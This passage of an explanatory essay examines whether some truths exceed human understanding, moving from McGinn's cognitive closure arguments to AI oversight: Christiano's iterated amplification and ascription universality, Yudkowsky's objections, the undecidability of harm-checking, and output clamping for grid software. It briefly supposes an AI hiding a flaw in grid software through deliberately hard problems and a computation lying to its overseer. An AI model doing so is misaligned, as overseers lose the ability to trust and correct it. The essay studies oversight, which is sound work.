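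McGinn's argument about consciousness applies only to minds that form their concepts through perception and introspection. He says we can just about imagine a mind that instead thinks about brains purely by reasoning, as people think about numbers. Such a mind might find the problem easy. Today's language models are not obviously minds of this kind, since they learn largely from the writing of people who formed their concepts through perception and introspection. On McGinn's view, making these models more intelligent would not be enough to solve the problem.

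If a mind's limits come from its structure, an AI with a different structure may have different limits, not just fewer. It might understand something that people cannot, and fail to understand something that people find obvious. These arguments make the first case possible, but they don't show how likely it is.

### Can we understand a question and be closed to its answer?

Daniel Dennett, another philosopher of mind, objected to the comparison with animals when he reviewed McGinn's work in 1991. A monkey can't answer questions about electrons, but it can't understand the questions either, so they don't baffle it. People understand questions about consciousness well enough to be baffled by them, so animals are no precedent for the predicament McGinn thinks we are in.

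Uriah Kriegel made the same objection in 2003, using the example of rats and trigonometry, and added an argument of his own. Bevandić (2017) explains both in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument*. Kriegel thinks a question's possible answers define it, so anyone who understands "Does John love Mary?" must also understand "John loves Mary" and "John does not love Mary". Someone who asks what John weighs doesn't need to know the answer, but must know that "150 pounds" is a possible answer and "yes" is not. So if people cannot conceive of anything that would solve the problem of consciousness, they don't fully understand the problem. In that case, Kriegel says, they are in no position to call it insoluble.

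Demircioglu answered the objection about animals in *On an argument from analogy for the possibility of human cognitive closure* (2016) by distinguishing linguistic from non-linguistic closure. He argues that a colour-blind animal is closed to redness, but not because it cannot understand questions about redness. People might have similar gaps. This supports a comparison with animals based on what species can sense, but McGinn has to show that there are things people cannot conceive. Differences in the senses are uncontroversial, and people have built instruments that detect ultraviolet light and radio waves.

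Nagel's example of people with a permanent mental age of nine is a closer precedent. Such a person could ask why the sky is blue but never be able to follow the answer. However, McGinn's definition is about types of mind, and this limit isn't a limit of the human type.

In *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, Demircioglu replied to Kriegel's own argument. According to Bevandić, Demircioglu offers several counterexamples. A child can ask where something is without being able to understand every possible answer, since some might involve the theory of relativity. A colour-blind person can ask what it is like to see red. Somebody who can count only to ten can still ask what John weighs. Demircioglu adds that McGinn does have a rough idea of the solution, which would explain how the brain produces consciousness much as biologists explain how the liver produces bile. And if people don't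 fully understand the problem, that may be because they lack the concepts they would need to solve it.

McGinn has since taken a similar position in *Interrogative Closure*, where he suggests that people are partly closed to the question of how the mind relates to the brain, and wholly closed to its answer. We ask how the mind "depends on" the brain or "emerges from" it, but we borrowed these words from other subjects, such as architecture and the weather, and they may not describe the real relation. So perhaps we can only ask something close to the right question.

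Demircioglu's replies to Kriegel seem convincing. It is reasonable to require that people know roughly what sort of thing would answer their question, but McGinn meets that requirement. Requiring that they be able to form every concept in the answer is much less plausible. People asked why the sun shines long before anyone had the concept of nuclear fusion. Kriegel could say that they were always capable of acquiring it, but asking the question doesn't seem to guarantee that.

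McGinn's later position raises a problem, however. Vlerick and Boudry suggest that if we are asking the wrong question, our confusion may come from the question itself, and there may be no hidden property P. They compare the search for P to asking how an eternal soul enters and leaves a mortal body, a question that has no scientific answer because it rests on a mistake.

### Having a theory without grasping it

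Vlerick and Boudry mainly object that McGinn shifts between two meanings of "understand". Representational closure means being unable in principle to produce a true theory of something. Imaginative closure, which they called "psychological closure" in 2017, means being unable to grasp a true theory intuitively, even when one has it. Pavlov reports two examples from their later work, curved space-time and the four-dimensional cube. People can reason well about both but apparently can't picture them.

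Vlerick and Boudry describe four situations that people could be in:

| Can people produce the true theory? | Do they have an intuitive grasp? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, of the true theory | The Earth's tilt as the cause of the seasons |
| No | No, and they could not grasp the true theory if someone gave it to them | Consciousness, according to McGinn |
| No | Yes, but of a false theory | Someone who is satisfied that the mind is a separate, non-physical substance, if McGinn is right |
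| Yes | No | Quantum superposition, perhaps |

They say McGinn overlooks the possibility that people might have the true theory of consciousness and still be baffled. He describes how baffling consciousness is and concludes that the true theory is out of reach. But whether a theory feels right is a poor guide to whether it is true. For centuries people found it obvious that the Sun moved around the Earth, and the idea that solid objects are mostly empty space once seemed absurd.

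In a reply, *McGinn'in Bilişsel Kapalılık Tezinin Bir Değerlendirmesi*, Pakize Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu (2020) argues that having a theory without grasping it isn't access to it. A seven-year-old who has just learned to read could read Newton's physics aloud from a book. If that counts as understanding, it isn't the kind McGinn was writing about. If it doesn't, understanding must also involve something in the person's mind, such as seeing how the theory's claims support one another. On this view, arguments that people can never grasp a theory of consciousness are also arguments that the theory is closed to them.

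Pavlov notes that physicists can't picture curved space-time but know from calculations and experiments that the theory is correct. Philosophers have many theories of consciousness that contradict each other, and people can represent all of them, so Pavlov asks how anyone would know which was true. McGinn's answer is that the true theory would make it clear how the brain produces experience, and no existing theory does.

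The seven-year-old has the words without the understanding, but a physicist who can't picture a theory can still derive new predictions from it, notice mistakes in other people's calculations and say what would change if an assumption were false. Deutsch seems to be in this position with Grover's algorithm, which he can prove correct without having an intuition of why it works. A lot of good science may be done with this kind of understanding, which is more than recitation but less than an intuitive grasp. Pavlov's problem is harder to dismiss, because there is no agreed test for theories of consciousness. But a feeling of clarity wouldn't be a reliable test, because many false theories have produced it.

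Vlerick and Boudry are also not entirely fair to McGinn. Their objection applies to his claim that nothing we could see in the brain would satisfy us, which relies on what people can imagine, but not to his homogeneity principle, which is about which concepts people can form at all. In the 1989 paper he supposes that God hands us P, and says we would then no longer be baffled. So he thinks the obstacle is forming the concept.

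### Telling closure from a problem nobody has solved yet

None of these objections rules out closure. Vlerick and Boudry say they have shown only that McGinn's argument fails, not that the human mind can understand everything. Fodor and Nagel make it plausible that some truths are beyond us, and we would need a strong argument, such as a successful version of Deutsch's, to show that no other being could grasp truths that we can't.

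It is much harder to identify a particular truth that is beyond the human mind. Consciousness is the best-known candidate, but the argument for it depends on the homogeneity principle and has no good answer to a researcher who combines people's reports with brain recordings. Bat experience is a more convincing candidate, though people may still be able to follow most of a theory about it without knowing what it is like to be a bat.

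There is also no known way to tell a closed problem from one that is merely unsolved. McGinn concedes that a long record of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". In the seventeenth century John Locke argued that our senses limit our ideas of matter so tightly that we would never have a true science of it or be able to say what solidity ultimately is. Like McGinn, he reasoned from the limits of the senses to the limits of our concepts, and from there to permanent ignorance. Physicists now explain solidity by the behaviour of electrons in atoms, and McGinn accepts that Locke seems to have been wrong, which is a reason for caution about McGinn's own argument.

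Bevandić suggests that people may be only "conceptually closed" to the answer, meaning that their present concepts are inadequate but could grow, perhaps through progress on a quite different problem. This would feel the same to them as McGinn's permanent closure. Kriegel is even gloomier than McGinn about our present ignorance. McGinn offers an explanation for it, whereas Kriegel writes that "we have no clue about why we have no clue about consciousness". But McGinn himself, in *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, calls closure "a biological law" and then says that the explanations people have offered for it are "not very impressive".

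Nobody has defined human understanding precisely enough to prove that a problem is beyond it, as mathematicians have proved that some problems are undecidable. Until someone does, people who are baffled by a theory, whether from a colleague or an AI, can't tell from their bafflement whether the theory is beyond them, difficult but within their reach, or wrong.

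## Can tools and teamwork take understanding beyond what one brain can do?

McGinn's argument is mostly about what a mind can learn from its own perception and introspection. But scientists work with instruments, notebooks, computers and colleagues. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis argue in *The end of science?* (2020) that this help makes closure much harder to defend, because the limits of an unaided brain are a poor guide to the limits of people who have it.

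### Aids to thought

People can't see ultraviolet light, but instruments can turn it into visible images. Boudry and colleagues think other aids extend thought in a similar way. Writing gives people more memory, and mathematics lets them reason about things they can't picture. Climate scientists can't work out the future of the atmosphere in their heads, so they build models and run them on computers. People also use metaphors to explain strange things through familiar ones, and they can build one metaphor on another. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, and Isaac Newton had earlier explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop.

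People can combine these aids and keep inventing new ones. Boudry and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof is on anyone who claims closure. McGinn would have to show that no combination of aids, including future ones, could bring people any closer to explaining consciousness. To show that, he would need to know a lot about consciousness, which is hard to reconcile with his view that we can't understand it.

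In one thought experiment, alien anthropologists visit Earth 40,000 years ago. They see that human brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and they predict that people will never understand curved space-time. Human biology has barely changed since then, but physicists now understand curved space-time well enough to build satellite navigation.

This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of closure, but it doesn't show that nothing is closed. History records only the theories people managed to form. An endless supply of combinations may also leave things out, just as Fodor's machine prints even numbers forever but never a 3. And even if no future invention would help with a problem, hardly anyone could prove it.

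McGinn could add that an ultraviolet camera works by turning ultraviolet light into an image people can already see, and that a better camera won't supply a type of concept people lack. The best reply is mathematics, which has given physicists concepts very unlike anything they perceive.

### A wall or a swamp?

Boudry and colleagues expect any limit to human understanding to be like a swamp, in which each step takes more effort than the last but no particular step is impossible. They quote the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that every advance in science makes the next one harder. People who write about closure often describe it instead as a wall, where inquiry suddenly stops.

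Suppose that the first advance in some field takes one researcher a year, and each later advance takes twice as much work as the one before. Ten advances would take 1,023 years of work, and twenty would take more than a million. No advance would be impossible, but doubling the researchers' budget would add only about one more.

The idea that understanding gets slower and harder fits the history of science better than the idea that it stops at an absolute limit. But for people with a deadline, such as the grid engineers, a problem that takes too long to understand is as bad as one they can never understand.

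### Quantum mechanics as a test case

Quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions, yet Richard Feynman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on it, said that "nobody understands quantum mechanics". To see why, suppose a particle of light can reach a detector by either of two routes. If only one route is open, the particle arrives with probability 1/4, so with both open we would expect 1/2.

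But physicists give each route an "amplitude", a complex number whose squared size is the probability, and add the amplitudes instead of the probabilities. Here each amplitude has size 1/2. If the two are in step, the probability of arrival is (1/2 + 1/2)² = 1. If they are exactly out of step, it is (1/2 − 1/2)² = 0, so opening a second route can stop the light from arriving at all.

Anyone can learn this calculation, but it is hard to picture what is happening. Boudry and colleagues use this to pose a dilemma for McGinn and Chomsky. If we are closed to the quantum world, closure is compatible with very successful science. If we aren't, feeling baffled by consciousness is only weak evidence that we are closed to it.

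They also think that physicists gradually become less baffled. Students first learn to picture the atom as a tiny solar system, then learn why that picture fails and replace it with better ones. They also borrow intuitions from ordinary waves. The uncertainty principle, for example, limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum. A similar limit applies to every wave:

Δx Δk ≥ 1/2

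Here Δx is how spread out the wave is, and Δk is the range of wavenumbers it contains (a wavenumber measures how tightly packed the ripples are). A short burst has to mix many wavenumbers, which is why a brief click has no clear pitch. The only step specific to quantum mechanics is that momentum is wavenumber multiplied by a constant, ħ, which gives Δx Δp ≥ ħ/2.

Experienced physicists can often guess the result of a calculation before they do it, and sense when an answer is wrong. This is less than a complete intuitive grasp, but it may be most of what an overseer needs. However, physicists take years to develop these intuitions, and they could use experiments to find out when a metaphor was misleading. The grid engineers may lack both the time to develop such intuitions and a safe way to run experiments.

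### Can a team understand something that none of its members does?

Boudry and colleagues say that probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, but that the scientific community does. *Science beyond individual understanding?* (2008) distinguishes understanding a scientific fact from understanding the full justification for believing it. Many physicists understand what the Higgs particle is after several years of hard work, but the full justification may be beyond any individual.

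Philosophers disagree about whether the community then understands it. Khalifa and Goldberg, in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?* (2025), argue that saying so is loose talk. When people say that neuroscientists as a community understand why hunger makes animals aggressive, they should mean that at least one neuroscientist understands it, partly thanks to the others, and has communicated it in the usual way. Khalifa and Goldberg discuss a paragraph from a review of this subject that draws on twelve publications by 67 co-authors, but they think it is the paragraph's readers and writers who understand. They compare automated research to a thermometer that posts a laboratory's readings on a website nobody visits. The laboratory team doesn't know the temperature, and a program that publishes its discoveries likewise only puts people in a position to understand them.

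Khalifa and Goldberg write about whole disciplines and take no view on smaller teams. Boyd (2021), in *Group Understanding*, thinks a team can understand something that no member does. In Boyd's example, specialists at a garage each know one part of a car. A car makes an odd noise because of a combination of brake and wheel alignment problems. The specialists rely on and talk to each other, so together they can find the cause, explain it to the owner and predict similar faults. At a second garage, equally skilled mechanics don't trust each other and rarely talk. They may still fix the car, but nobody there could say what was wrong with it.

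For oversight, whether the team would notice a flaw matters more than whether we call this "understanding". Boyd's first garage probably would notice a flaw that arose from two parts together, which people who each read a separate section of an argument tend to miss. But Boyd treats it as a strength of that garage that its specialists take each other's work for granted, and treats constant double-checking as a weakness of the other. An overseer should want some double-checking. The Ohio operators took their alarm system for granted in the same way before the 2003 blackout.

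A team also needs a way to reach a verdict. Suppose the grid software is safe only if both its control logic and its model of the grid are sound. One reviewer doubts only the model, another doubts only the logic, and a third accepts both. If they vote on each part separately, both parts pass two to one, even though two of the three reviewers think the software is unsafe. Boyd uses a case with the same structure to show that we can't work out what a group understands just by counting what its members believe.

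### Christiano's question

Paul Christiano formerly ran OpenAI's team for aligning language models (Filan, 2021). In *Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019), he asks whether a large enough team of people could carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work but are fundamentally beyond human understanding.

He asks because of a training method he proposed, called iterated amplification, which works like this:

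1. A person gets a question that is too hard for them and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of an AI assistant answer the easier questions, and the person combines the answers.
3. Developers train a new assistant to give, on its own, the answers that the person gave with help.
4. The person then works with copies of the new assistant, which can handle harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

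If the training worked perfectly, the result would be equivalent to a huge tree of people, each passing smaller questions to others who can do the same. Christiano calls this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

Suppose a tree of people checked the grid argument, with everyone above the bottom level splitting their question into ten. Giving each of the ten million steps to a different person would take seven levels below the top and about 11.1 million people in total. If splitting a question, checking a step and combining answers each took ten minutes, they would finish in two and a half hours. In practice, AI imitations would replace nearly all of them. But nobody in the tree would have read the whole argument, and a flaw that depended on two distant steps would go unnoticed unless somebody thought to ask about it.

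### What ascription universality requires

Christiano wants the overseeing system to be at least as well informed as any computation it oversees, a condition he calls ascription universality. People can learn what the overseer believes by asking it, but the other computation might lie or might not answer questions at all. Christiano therefore allows any reasonable way of inferring what that computation believes. For example, someone might infer from a chess program's moves that it expects Black to win a certain line of play. The overseer's beliefs must be at least as good as those that any such method would reveal.

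It can't be more accurate on every question, because even an ignorant system is sometimes lucky. Christiano instead defines "better informed" by whom we would trust:

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[X] | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)]

Here 𝔼₁ stands for the overseer's estimates, 𝔼₂ for the computation's and 𝔼 for our own. X is any quantity with a limited range, and Φ is any simple fact about the overseer's and the computation's estimates. The equation means that, once we learn Φ, our best estimate of X is what we expect the overseer's to be. For example, if the overseer puts the chance of a blackout at 2 per cent and the AI's computation implies 10 per cent, we should still believe 2 per cent, because we expect the overseer to have already taken account of the information in the computation.

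No single overseer could meet this standard for every computation, since some larger computation will always contain more knowledge. Christiano therefore compares the overseer with one computation at a time and lets the overseer's resources grow to match. He hopes the overseer would need to be only slightly more powerful than the computation it oversees, much as Turing's universal machine can imitate any other machine with a modest loss of speed. This goal is more practical than Deutsch's. Christiano asks whether people with AI help can keep up with a particular system using reasonable resources, while Deutsch asks whether they could understand anything given enough time.

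The definition depends on who is trusting the overseer. People who knew no chemistry might reasonably trust one that missed a danger obvious to any chemist.

### An example that works, and some that might not

In Christiano's simplest example, an AI searches for a program that answers past questions well, then uses it on new ones. Suppose this program draws its conclusions from rules, such as the rules of poker and the rule that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he is lying. A team with the same past data could work out how well these rules predict the data, use Bayes' theorem to estimate how likely the rules are to be true, and then follow the program's deductions from them.

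Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the team starts out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that Bob's twitch means anything. If it does, twitching and bluffing should match in 80 per cent of hands, and if it doesn't, in 50 per cent. After forty hands with 32 matches, the evidence favours the twitch meaning something by about 2,230 to 1, and the team should be about 96 per cent sure that it does. Different people could do different parts of this calculation, and the team would end up knowing both the program's conclusion and the reasons for it.

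Other programs are harder to understand, such as one that might predict what happens in a room by simulating every atom in it. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a lot of information about them, but nothing in it is labeled "Alice". The team would have to search for a theory that connected the atoms to the people. Christiano hopes that this wouldn't be much harder than finding the simulation. He worries more about methods that work even though no argument that people could understand explains why.

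Christiano thought that none of the practical schemes he listed was plausibly universal without further mechanisms, even if the idealised version was. Even with perfect AI assistants, showing people arbitrary, complicated inputs would probably lead some of them to behave badly. He would therefore limit people to a small set of inputs they could handle sensibly, but this would cut them off from knowledge they can use only when they see more. Real assistants would also be imperfect. The same doubt about universality applied to debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge.

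### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, had already criticised the approach in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018), which includes Christiano's replies. He called the tree of people a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after Searle's thought experiment. Even if Searle's room could order food in Chinese, the man inside couldn't make it order what he likes. Similarly, he argued, a system built from good people wouldn't necessarily do good things if none of them understood what it was doing.

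Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. But he argued that a system becomes dangerous only if something in it is searching for ways to achieve a bad goal. He hoped to start with weak assistants that did no such searching, combine them in a way that didn't introduce it, and repeat.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the system would be very capable. He imagined workers who each exist for one day, start with only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the network's error changes. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, the full table of this information would have a trillion entries, and the method avoids writing it out. Yudkowsky could think of no everyday metaphor that would explain this well enough for someone to use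 it in a design. The workers might produce the method by blindly following the rules of a smarter program, but then their good intentions would not affect what the program did.

Christiano replied that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers, and suggested running experiments. He thought teams could do things that seemed to him harder than inventing this method. He and Yudkowsky agreed that a system running a million times slower than its rivals would be useless, and Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown would be almost fatal. He thought they mainly disagreed about how far people can divide up thinking.

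Yudkowsky's one-day limit seems to be a serious problem. If a concept takes a year to learn, someone who works for a day can follow rules about it but can't use it to notice that something is wrong. The physicists in Boudry and colleagues' example had years to develop their intuitions. The success of science is therefore good evidence that experts who train for a long time and talk to each other can understand more than one brain can, but much weaker evidence that strangers who each do a small task can. Christiano hasn't described a way of dividing the work that would get round this, though Yudkowsky hasn't shown that there isn't one.

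### What happened when researchers tried it

In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested iterated amplification on simple computing problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. They used a program in place of the human. The method worked, but these problems were already known to split neatly into smaller ones.

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested the idea on people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). The experiment used short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged whether a single step of an argument was valid, without seeing the review or the other steps. This exposed some of the false claims, because their arguments contained implausible steps. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments of a few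 steps. If people disagree this much about film reviews, a tree of millions checking a grid argument would need a very good way to settle disputes.

In 2021 researchers at OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole novels by summarising short sections, then summarising the summaries. People could score its work without reading the whole book. The summaries were usually sensible, and for about 5 per cent of books they matched the quality of human ones. But they often read like lists of events, and they recorded what happened in each part better than they showed how the parts fitted together.

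Ought later turned to building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. Other developers made models more capable largely by training them on tasks with testable results, not by building their reasoning from steps people had approved. In 2018 Christiano described inventing new algorithms as far beyond the machine learning of the time. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an AI system that had found several, including a way to multiply certain matrices with fewer multiplications. AI systems have become much more capable, but no one has settled whether a team of people, each seeing a small part, could together know everything such a system has learned.

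## Are some true explanations too long for anyone to follow?

People could be unable to follow an explanation simply because it is too long. The grid argument has ten million steps. Someone who read one step a second without stopping would need about 116 days and would miss the three-month deadline. At that rate, an argument with a trillion steps would take one person about 31,700 years, and would still take almost 32 years if a thousand people shared the work.

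### A proof that fills 200 terabytes

Proofs this long already exist. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could say whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that the numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured this way but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot.

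There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour that many numbers, so no computer could try them all. The three researchers split the problem into a million cases, split those again, and ran 800 processor cores for about two days. Their proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. UT Austin's *Marijn Heule Uses Texas' Stampede Supercomputer to Crack 200-Terabyte Math Proof* (2016) compares this to all the digitised text in the US Library of Congress. Someone reading 250 six-byte words a minute would need roughly 250,000 years to finish it. A report from the news agency AFP, *Longest maths proof would take 10 billion years to read* (2016), gives a much larger figure, which would mean reading only about nine words a day.

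People can still follow parts of the result. The program that translated the problem into logic has only 19 lines, so a person can check that the computer worked on the right question. The final step is also easy to follow. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have the same colour, and 625 and 7,800 both have the other colour. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², giving 7,825 either colour would complete a triple of a single colour.

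This seems like a good explanation until someone asks why those four numbers always have those colours, because the researchers' only answer is the computer search. They describe such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, and ask whether there is a proof that people could read.

### Why "no" can take longer to prove than "yes"

The proof that a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 is very short, because anyone can present one and a computer can check it in a second. There is no similar way to prove that no colouring exists.

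Computer scientists call evidence like the colouring a certificate. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². If n is 100, n² is 10,000, whereas 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. If someone supplies 300 names, a computer only has to check 44,850 pairs. But if no such group exists, it is hard to think of short evidence for that. Nobody knows whether this problem is in co-NP, the class of problems for which every "no" has a short certificate.

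If NP and co-NP are different classes, some truths have no short proof. The argument uses tautologies, which are logical formulas that are true whatever their variables stand for, such as "x or not x":

1. Deciding whether a formula is a tautology is one of the hardest problems in co-NP, because a computer can quickly translate any other problem in co-NP into it.
2. Suppose some proof system had a short proof of every tautology. Those proofs would be certificates, so the tautology problem would also be in NP.
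3. Every other problem in co-NP would then be in NP too, and the two classes would be the same.
4. So if the classes differ, every proof system leaves some tautologies without short proofs.

A proof system here is any set of rules that lets a computer check proofs quickly, so changing the rules of logic would not help. In the 1970s, Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow started the search for a system with short proofs of everything, according to *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo* (2008). Nobody has found one or proved that none exists.

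Most experts expect that no proof system gives every tautology a short proof, but this is a conjecture. Proving it would also settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Proving that P and NP differ, however, wouldn't prove the conjecture, because every tautology might still have a short proof that was hard to find.

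P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow told readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he was 96 per cent confident that P and NP differ. He had lowered his confidence from 97 to 95 per cent after AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long some of these problems must take to solve. He raised it again when Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. So the experts are probably right about P and NP, but they were recently wrong about a closely related conjecture.

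### Proofs that are long in one system and short in another

Mathematicians have proved that some truths need very long proofs in particular proof systems. The best-known example is the pigeonhole principle, which implies that 1,001 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 1,000 holes. A logician can write this as a formula with about a million variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole.

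Many computer programs reason with a single rule called resolution, which infers "A or B" from "x or A" and "not x or B". In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the length of resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of holes. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson describes how standard programs try one arrangement of pigeons after another without finding the general reason why all of them fail. A person can see that reason by counting the pigeons and the holes. Frege systems, which resemble textbook logic, can express counting and have short proofs of the principle.

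Kurt Gödel had noticed a more extreme version of this in the 1930s. Suppose S is a consistent set of axioms for arithmetic, and let G be the sentence "G has no proof in S shorter than a billion symbols". If G had such a proof, S could also prove that the proof existed, and therefore that G was false, which would make S inconsistent. So G is true and has no short proof in S. It does have a long one, which rules out each candidate shorter than a billion symbols in turn. But anyone who assumes that S is consistent can show that G is true in a few lines. S can't prove G this way, because Gödel had also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

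Two later theorems make the point general:

- The statement that S has no contradiction shorter than m symbols takes only about log m symbols to write. Its shortest proof in S grows at least as fast as some fixed power of m, so the proof is exponentially longer than the statement. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) credits this result to Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák.
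- If mathematicians add to S any statement that S can't prove, some existing theorems get shorter proofs, and the saving can exceed any computable function chosen in advance. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved this, and *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes a computer-checked version.

These results hold whether or not NP equals co-NP, and they also apply to less artificial changes of system. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* describes a weak form of arithmetic in which allowing induction over a wider class of statements shortens some proofs super-exponentially, but then adding certain more powerful principles hardly shortens proofs any further.

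Many researchers suspect that for every proof system, some other system has much shorter proofs of some tautologies. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) presents this as a conjecture. If it is true, NP and co-NP differ, so proving it is at least as hard as proving that they differ.

This gives some support to Deutsch's optimism, because a new idea can turn an argument too long to follow into a short one. But the reader has to accept the new idea. If an AI offered the grid engineers a twenty-page argument based on an unfamiliar axiom, they would need some reason to believe the axiom.

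These theorems also can't show that the grid argument has no short version, because they apply either to infinite families of statements or to one fixed system. Any single true statement has a one-line proof in a system that includes it as an axiom, although that proof would give a regulator no reason to believe the statement.

### Can a program decide whether another program is harmful?

The engineers cannot build a tool that correctly reports, for every possible control program, whether it is dangerous, if danger depends on what the program computes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Deutsch's example of an undecidable function comes from this result. Rice's theorem extends it to every property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. The theorem does not cover properties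 of a program's text, such as its length.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, apply the same reasoning to harm:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would harm people.
2. Take any program T, running in isolation so that it can't harm anyone. Write a new program that first runs T and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
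3. The new program is harmful if and only if T stops.
4. So the checker could be used to find out whether any program stops, which Turing proved to be impossible.

They conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than the best human minds. The theorem is correct, but this conclusion is too strong. They define containment as stopping an AI whenever there is reason to predict harm and letting it run otherwise. A more cautious checker could answer "safe", "harmful" or "don't know", and the regulator could refuse every program not judged "safe". This would block some harmless programs, but the theorem doesn't rule out a checker whose "safe" verdicts are always right.

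Engineers can also design programs to be easy to verify. Suppose the grid software proposes an output x for a power station that must stay between 200 and 500 megawatts. A separate program could send the station min(max(x, 200), 500) instead. Whatever x is, the result lies between 200 and 500, and the proof takes two lines. If the grid software gives no answer within a second, the separate program could send a default value in that range, so the station would receive a permitted value even if the software never stopped. This would guarantee that the station is never sent a value outside its limits, without anyone having to understand the grid software, though a bad combination of permitted outputs could still cause a blackout.

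Alfonseca and colleagues accept that these methods work for restricted programs, such as train schedulers, but think they are useless for a superintelligence, which would take the state of the whole world as its input. Such a broad input does make it harder to prove that everything the system does is harmless. But a separate program that limits what the system can send to a power station works the same way whatever the system's input.

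One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples, the search for "busy beavers", has turned out better than they expected. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that leaves the most marks on its tape before stopping, among machines with the same number of internal states. Finding it requires working out which of the other machines never stop. They pointed out that about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) describes how an online collaboration has since settled every five-state machine with a computer-checked proof of 27,274 lines. There is still no method that works for every machine, and the six-state record holder from 2010 runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

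Today's AI models are harder to analyse than well-designed programs for a different reason: they have no design to consult. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), on Computational Complexity, Fortnow writes that despite Rice's theorem, people usually knew how a well-designed program worked, or was supposed to work. With neural networks, people can for the most part only study the inputs and outputs.

Turing's result doesn't apply to real computers left to run on their own. A machine with B bits of memory has only 2ᴮ possible states, so after that many steps it has either stopped or begun to repeat itself, and someone could always find out which by waiting. With only 1,000 bits, however, the wait could be about 10³⁰¹ steps, so the practical obstacle is time rather than undecidability.

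### How much do these limits matter in practice?

Many of these results concern the worst cases. Fortnow notes that good tools now solve or approximate many practical examples of problems that are hard in general, including the travelling salesman problem. An approximate answer is often enough. A grid operator, for example, needs a safe schedule that is cheap enough, even if it isn't the cheapest possible.

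This is less reassuring when someone else chooses the problem. Aaronson answers the worst-case objection by saying that nearly all complexity theorists also believe some NP problems are hard on average, and that modern cryptography depends on this. Codes work because people can deliberately produce hard problems. An AI that wanted to hide a flaw in the grid software might be able to do something similar.

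A long proof may also have a short version that nobody has found. Computer-checked proofs are usually much longer than proofs written for human readers. The ratio of their lengths is called the "de Bruijn factor", which Fortnow discusses in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), on Computational Complexity. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), Anthropic's proof about VP and VNP has 70 pages of text and 73,000 lines of Lean, or about a thousand lines a page. At that rate, a grid argument with ten million lines of Lean would take about 9,600 pages of text, which a hundred engineers could divide into 96 pages each.

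Sometimes a new idea replaces a huge search. The Erdős discrepancy problem is whether an endless list of +1s and −1s can be arranged so that the sums along evenly spaced terms all stay within some fixed limit. In 2014 a computer proof the size of Wikipedia showed that they can't all stay between −2 and 2. A year later Tao proved that they can't stay within any fixed limit, using an argument that mathematicians can read. The Aperiodical's *Just how big is a big proof* (2016) mentions both in a round-up of very long proofs.

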